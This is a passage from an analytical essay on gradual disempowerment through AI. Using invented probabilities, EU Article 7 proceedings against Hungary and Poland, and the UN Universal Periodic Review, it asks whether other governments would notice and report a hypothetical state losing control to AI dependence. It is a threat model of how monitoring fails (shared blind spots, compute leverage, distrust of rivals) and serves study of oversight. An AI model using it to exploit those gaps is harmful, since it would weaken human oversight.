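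The members may also have to agree before the body can publish a finding. If the body works by consensus and each of the 20 members independently has a 10% chance of objecting, the finding has about a 12% chance of passing (0.9^20). Under a four-fifths rule, it could pass with up to four objections, which raises the chance to about 96%.

The table combines these steps to give the chance that the body publishes a finding about Maravia.

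| Who has to agree to publish | No shared blind spot | 30% chance of a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| No member | 99% | 69% |
| Four fifths of the members | 95% | 66% |
| Every member | 12% | 8% |

With these numbers, the publication rule matters most. Under consensus, removing the shared blind spot would raise the chance of a finding only from 8% to 12%, but switching to a four-fifths rule would raise it to 66%. The UN's scientific panel on AI needs no government's approval to publish, so it belongs in the top row, where the shared blind spot is the main danger.

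Real values could be very different. The 20% reflects what a foreign government can learn about Maravia from public documents, diplomats and spies. It may be too high, since nobody may have collected the most revealing facts. At 5%, all 20 members would miss the problem 36% of the time even without a shared blind spot.

The 30% stands for anything that misleads every member at once, such as AI models that make the same mistakes, a theory that all their economists believe, or missing data. Governments do not routinely test their officials with planted errors, so it is close to certain that every member lacks the evidence such tests would provide.

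The 10% stands for a member's reasons to protect Maravia, such as trade, friendship or fear of being next. The assumption that members act independently is probably least realistic here, because several may object for the same reason. If five of the 20 were sure to object, a finding would fail even under the four-fifths rule.

### Competition and who falls behind

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push governments towards AI, since a state that keeps relying on people may fall behind its rivals. They cite MacInnes and colleagues, who argue that when states compete, "what is effective becomes mandatory" whether or not it is good for people. A government could restrict AI or tax it heavily, but this would probably slow its growth. Kulveit and colleagues think such measures will mostly delay disempowerment, and will be much less effective if few countries adopt them.

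If every government gives in to this pressure, no alert members remain. If some hold out, they stay alert but their economies fall behind. Suppose, again with invented figures, that countries that restrict AI produce half of the members' combined output and grow by 2% a year, while the rest grow by 5%. After 20 years, the countries with restrictions would still produce 36% of the total, or 18% if the rest grew by 10% a year.

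The holdouts would have less weight in a body that sets dues by the size of each economy, but even with 18% of world output they could easily pay for a small monitoring body. Even if Kulveit and colleagues are right about the direction of change, these alert members could still have decades to speak up.

Competition might not always favour the most automated state, either. Maravia's officials now catch only a quarter of planted errors, and a rival whose officials caught most of them might do better in a crisis. Jedlička cites the historian Alex Roland, who argues that even military technology is not inevitable, because people decide whether to use an invention. That is true of governments with time to choose, but less convincing for a government that thinks its enemy has already adopted the technology.

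### Where the computing power is

In 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. China had 15% and the rest of the world 10%. American institutions produced 59 notable AI models that year, Chinese institutions 35, and institutions in all other countries 13.

These figures show where companies build and run AI, but they don't measure how much influence citizens have lost. Still, if governments anywhere come to rely on AI profits instead of taxes on people, the United States and China are likely candidates to be the first. That would fit what Kulveit and colleagues expect, which is that the most powerful economies could have the most disempowered populations. Other governments might notice, but they would be judging the countries that supply their AI.

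The Panel mentions the "coercive power of withdrawing compute support", a supplier's ability to cut a country off from the computers its AI runs on. This power could affect how members vote on a finding more than what they notice. Suppose Maravia hosted the companies whose systems the other 20 members used, and this raised each member's chance of objecting from 10% to 30%. The chance of a finding passing a four-fifths vote would then fall from 96% to about 24%.

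Having two main suppliers is better than having one. If ten members used American systems and ten used Chinese ones, and each group had an independent 30% chance of a shared blind spot, the chance that everyone missed the problem would fall from 31% to about 14%. That estimate is optimistic, because models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. The Panel notes that single firms hold 80% or more of the market at several steps in the chip supply chain, but this concentration matters less here because two models can run on the same chips and still give different answers.

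If the two groups were also political blocs, Maravia's own bloc might miss the problem while the opposing bloc noticed it, and the warning would then come from Maravia's rivals.

### Uneven spread

So far AI has spread unevenly. More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, but the Panel says adoption in the global South lags far behind the North. Some countries have passed AI laws that contradict one another.

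Effects also seem to differ between rich countries. In the United States, employment fell by roughly 15% in relative terms among workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI, while Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The comparison is rough because the American figure covers only young workers. The Panel still treats the comparison as evidence that the same technology can have different results under different institutions.

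Such differences would let a monitoring body compare countries. If Maravia needed over a year to restart benefit payments without AI, and a similar country with stricter rules needed two weeks, Maravia could not easily blame the delay on the complexity of modern government.

Countries that use little AI may still fail to notice disempowerment in other member states. The Panel cites UN figures showing that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the main discussions on AI governance. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy, and most governments in advanced economies lack the technical staff to keep up with AI. A government that has barely used AI may employ people who can run a pension system by hand, but it may have nobody whose job is to check whether Maravia's officials still can.

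Foreign officials might also admire Maravia's prosperity and its satisfied voters, and go home and recommend the same system.

Premise 6 therefore looks weak for the early years, at least as a claim about what members can notice. If competition pushes governments in the same direction, the premise will become more plausible over time, so members would do best to examine one another while they still differ.

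### Hungary and Poland

Members' responses to a problem they have noticed are easier to study, because EU governments have had to judge two fellow members. Article 7 of the Treaty on European Union allows them to suspend some of a member's rights, including its vote, if it seriously violates the EU's basic values. The European Commission began this procedure against Poland in 2017. The European Parliament began it against Hungary in 2018, over judicial independence, corruption, media freedom and the rights of minorities and migrants. According to LB.ua's *ЗМІ* (2026), the EU has never used the procedure against any other country, and neither case reached sanctions.

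Four fifths of the governments must agree, and the Parliament must consent, to declare "a clear risk of a serious breach", as the website Democratic Decay explains. Suspending a country's vote requires every government except the accused one to agree, according to Euronews (2025). The governments held eight hearings on Hungary between September 2019 and May 2025, but European Movement Ireland's *Just the Facts* notes that they had not voted even on whether there was a clear risk.

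The other member states had plenty of information. But some EU decisions, notably on foreign affairs, need every member's vote, and Kyiv Post reported that some governments thought it would be counterproductive to alienate Hungary. The two accused countries could also protect each other. Painot explains in *The use of Article 7 as a protection tool* that two accused members can block sanctions if each keeps its vote in the other's case. Lawyers could answer that neither vote should count, because a treaty should be read in a way that gives it effect. But both countries could still veto other decisions that need every member's vote.

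The timing of the hearings also depended on politics. Coman and Thinus show that some presidencies of the Council, where the governments meet, emphasized the procedure more than others. In June 2021 Human Rights Watch (2021) complained that the Council had not looked at Hungary under Article 7 since December 2019.

This case is a problem for anyone who hopes that alert members will correct the others. Two compromised members were enough to threaten the strictest vote, even though most of the governments were democracies. Gradual disempowerment could affect many more than two. Members could then fail collectively when they voted, even if most of them had separately noticed the problem.

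As a test of detection, however, the case counts against premise 6. The European Parliament publicly accused a named member in 2018, and the Commission analyses each member state in detail in its rule-of-law report. Human Rights Watch objected that the report had no consequences for governments that failed to meet their obligations, which is a failure to act on findings rather than a failure to make them. The Parliament and the Commission could both speak without waiting for the governments to agree.

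Members of the European Parliament also have party loyalties. Fidesz, the party of Hungary's former prime minister Viktor Orbán, belonged to the Parliament's largest political family, the European People's Party (EPP), until 2021. Klára Dobrev, a Hungarian social democrat, accused the EPP of looking away for more than ten years, according to tportal's *Mađarska mijenja zakone i vraća europski novac*.

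Both countries changed course after their own voters removed the government. Poland's case closed in 2024, after a coalition led by Donald Tusk replaced the Law and Justice party. In Hungary, Péter Magyar defeated Orbán in the election of April 2026, and by November the new government had changed more than a hundred laws. The Parliament was due to vote in December on ending the procedure, which requires a two-thirds majority.

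The EPP, which now includes Magyar's party, wanted to close the case. Groups further to the right were likely to agree, because they had opposed the case from the start. LB.ua counted 184 EPP members and almost 200 in those groups, which together left them about 100 short of the 480 votes needed. The outcome therefore depended on the socialists, liberals and greens, who were more cautious.

Outside pressure may have helped Hungarian voters remove Orbán. The EU froze billions of euros in funding, and Dobrev argues that his system collapsed because the money stopped in 2022. But she was one of his opponents, and almost four years passed before he lost. Even if she is right, the pressure worked through an election. If Maravia's voters replaced their government, the new ministers might still be unable to run pensions without the AI system.

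### Criticism at the United Nations

Governments can also criticise one another without taking a vote. In the UN's Universal Periodic Review, all 193 members take turns answering questions about human rights and receiving recommendations from other governments. The review is a good test of what members will say about one another when nobody can stop them.

Their criticism carries some information. *State Human Rights Performance and Recommendations under the Universal Periodic Review* (Cox, 2019) found that states with worse records on civil and political rights generally receive more recommendations. Powerful states are questioned too. The number of governments that sent China questions before its review rose from nine in 2009 to 36 in 2024, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *China's UPR*, although the recommendations it received mixed criticism with support.

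Terman and Byun (2021), in *Punishment and Politicization in the International Human Rights Regime*, found that governments tend to criticise adversaries on sensitive issues that threaten the target's power and legitimacy, and to criticise friends on safer topics.

Few accusations would threaten a government's legitimacy more than the claim that its citizens no longer influence it. If the pattern holds, Maravia's rivals would readily make this claim, while its friends would raise something milder, perhaps training for officials who use AI.

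A government's strategic partners also have more influence when they do criticise it. Terman and Voeten (2018) found that governments accept recommendations from strategic partners more often than nearly identical ones from states with weaker ties. So the members most likely to raise disempowerment may be the least likely to persuade Maravia to act. But accepting a recommendation is a diplomatic act, and doesn't show whether the government or anyone else believes the criticism.

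A government can also skip its review, as the United States did in November 2025 (CGLJ, *United States Opts Out of Universal Periodic Review*, 2025). Lane and Storey (2026) describe several cases of "non-cooperation" and "withdrawal", and argue that the review's universal coverage has broken down. Other governments can still criticise an absent country, but it doesn't have to answer them in person.

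### Why people may not believe a rival

Outsiders can have little reason to believe a rival's accusation, even when it is true and based on excellent intelligence. Terman points out that states gain socially from stigmatising those that break international norms. A rival could therefore benefit from accusing Maravia even if Maravia had done nothing wrong.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one state in five is disempowered, and that a rival accuses 90% of disempowered states and 70% of healthy ones. If the rival accuses Maravia, the chance that Maravia is disempowered rises only from 20% to 24%.

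A friendly government, which values the relationship, accuses a disempowered state only 30% of the time and a healthy one 2% of the time. If it accuses Maravia, the chance that Maravia is disempowered rises from 20% to 79%. Its accusation is stronger evidence than the rival's, even if it knows no more, because it had a reason to keep quiet.

Suppose only five of Maravia's 20 fellow members are close enough friends for others to believe them. Each has a 20% chance of noticing the problem and, having noticed, a 30% chance of saying so. The chance that at least one does both is 1 − 0.94⁵, or about 27%. In the earlier case, where a warning from any member was enough, the chance that at least one would notice was 99%. Uneven spread can therefore also fail for lack of credibility, even when many governments have noticed.

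Maravia's government could use these doubts. Orbán's allies did something similar in Hungary's case, although the accusers there were fellow EU members rather than enemies. Kinga Gál, who leads a right-wing group in the European Parliament, called the Article 7 procedure a form of blackmail, according to ABC Color's *La Eurocámara tantea el cierre del expediente a Hungría* (2026). Her group also alleged double standards, a complaint that can persuade people who accept every fact in the case. If a rival accused Maravia but ignored one of its own allies in the same condition, Maravia could fairly point this out even though the accusation was true.

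A rival can solve part of this problem by giving a monitoring body evidence that the body can check. Inspectors in Iraq could use other governments' intelligence because they could visit the sites. A rival might pass on a leaked memo showing that Maravia's ministry had tried to pay benefits by hand and failed. The body could then ask to watch the ministry try again. If Maravia agreed, nobody would have to trust the rival. If it refused, that would be only weak evidence of a problem, since a healthy government might also refuse to let outsiders experiment with its payments.

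The rival might also prefer to keep the memo secret. Knowing that an adversary's ministries can't work without a particular AI system is valuable in a conflict, and publishing the memo would encourage the adversary to fix the dependence. If the rival's own ministries were just as dependent, it would have another reason to keep quiet, because the monitoring body might ask to test them next.
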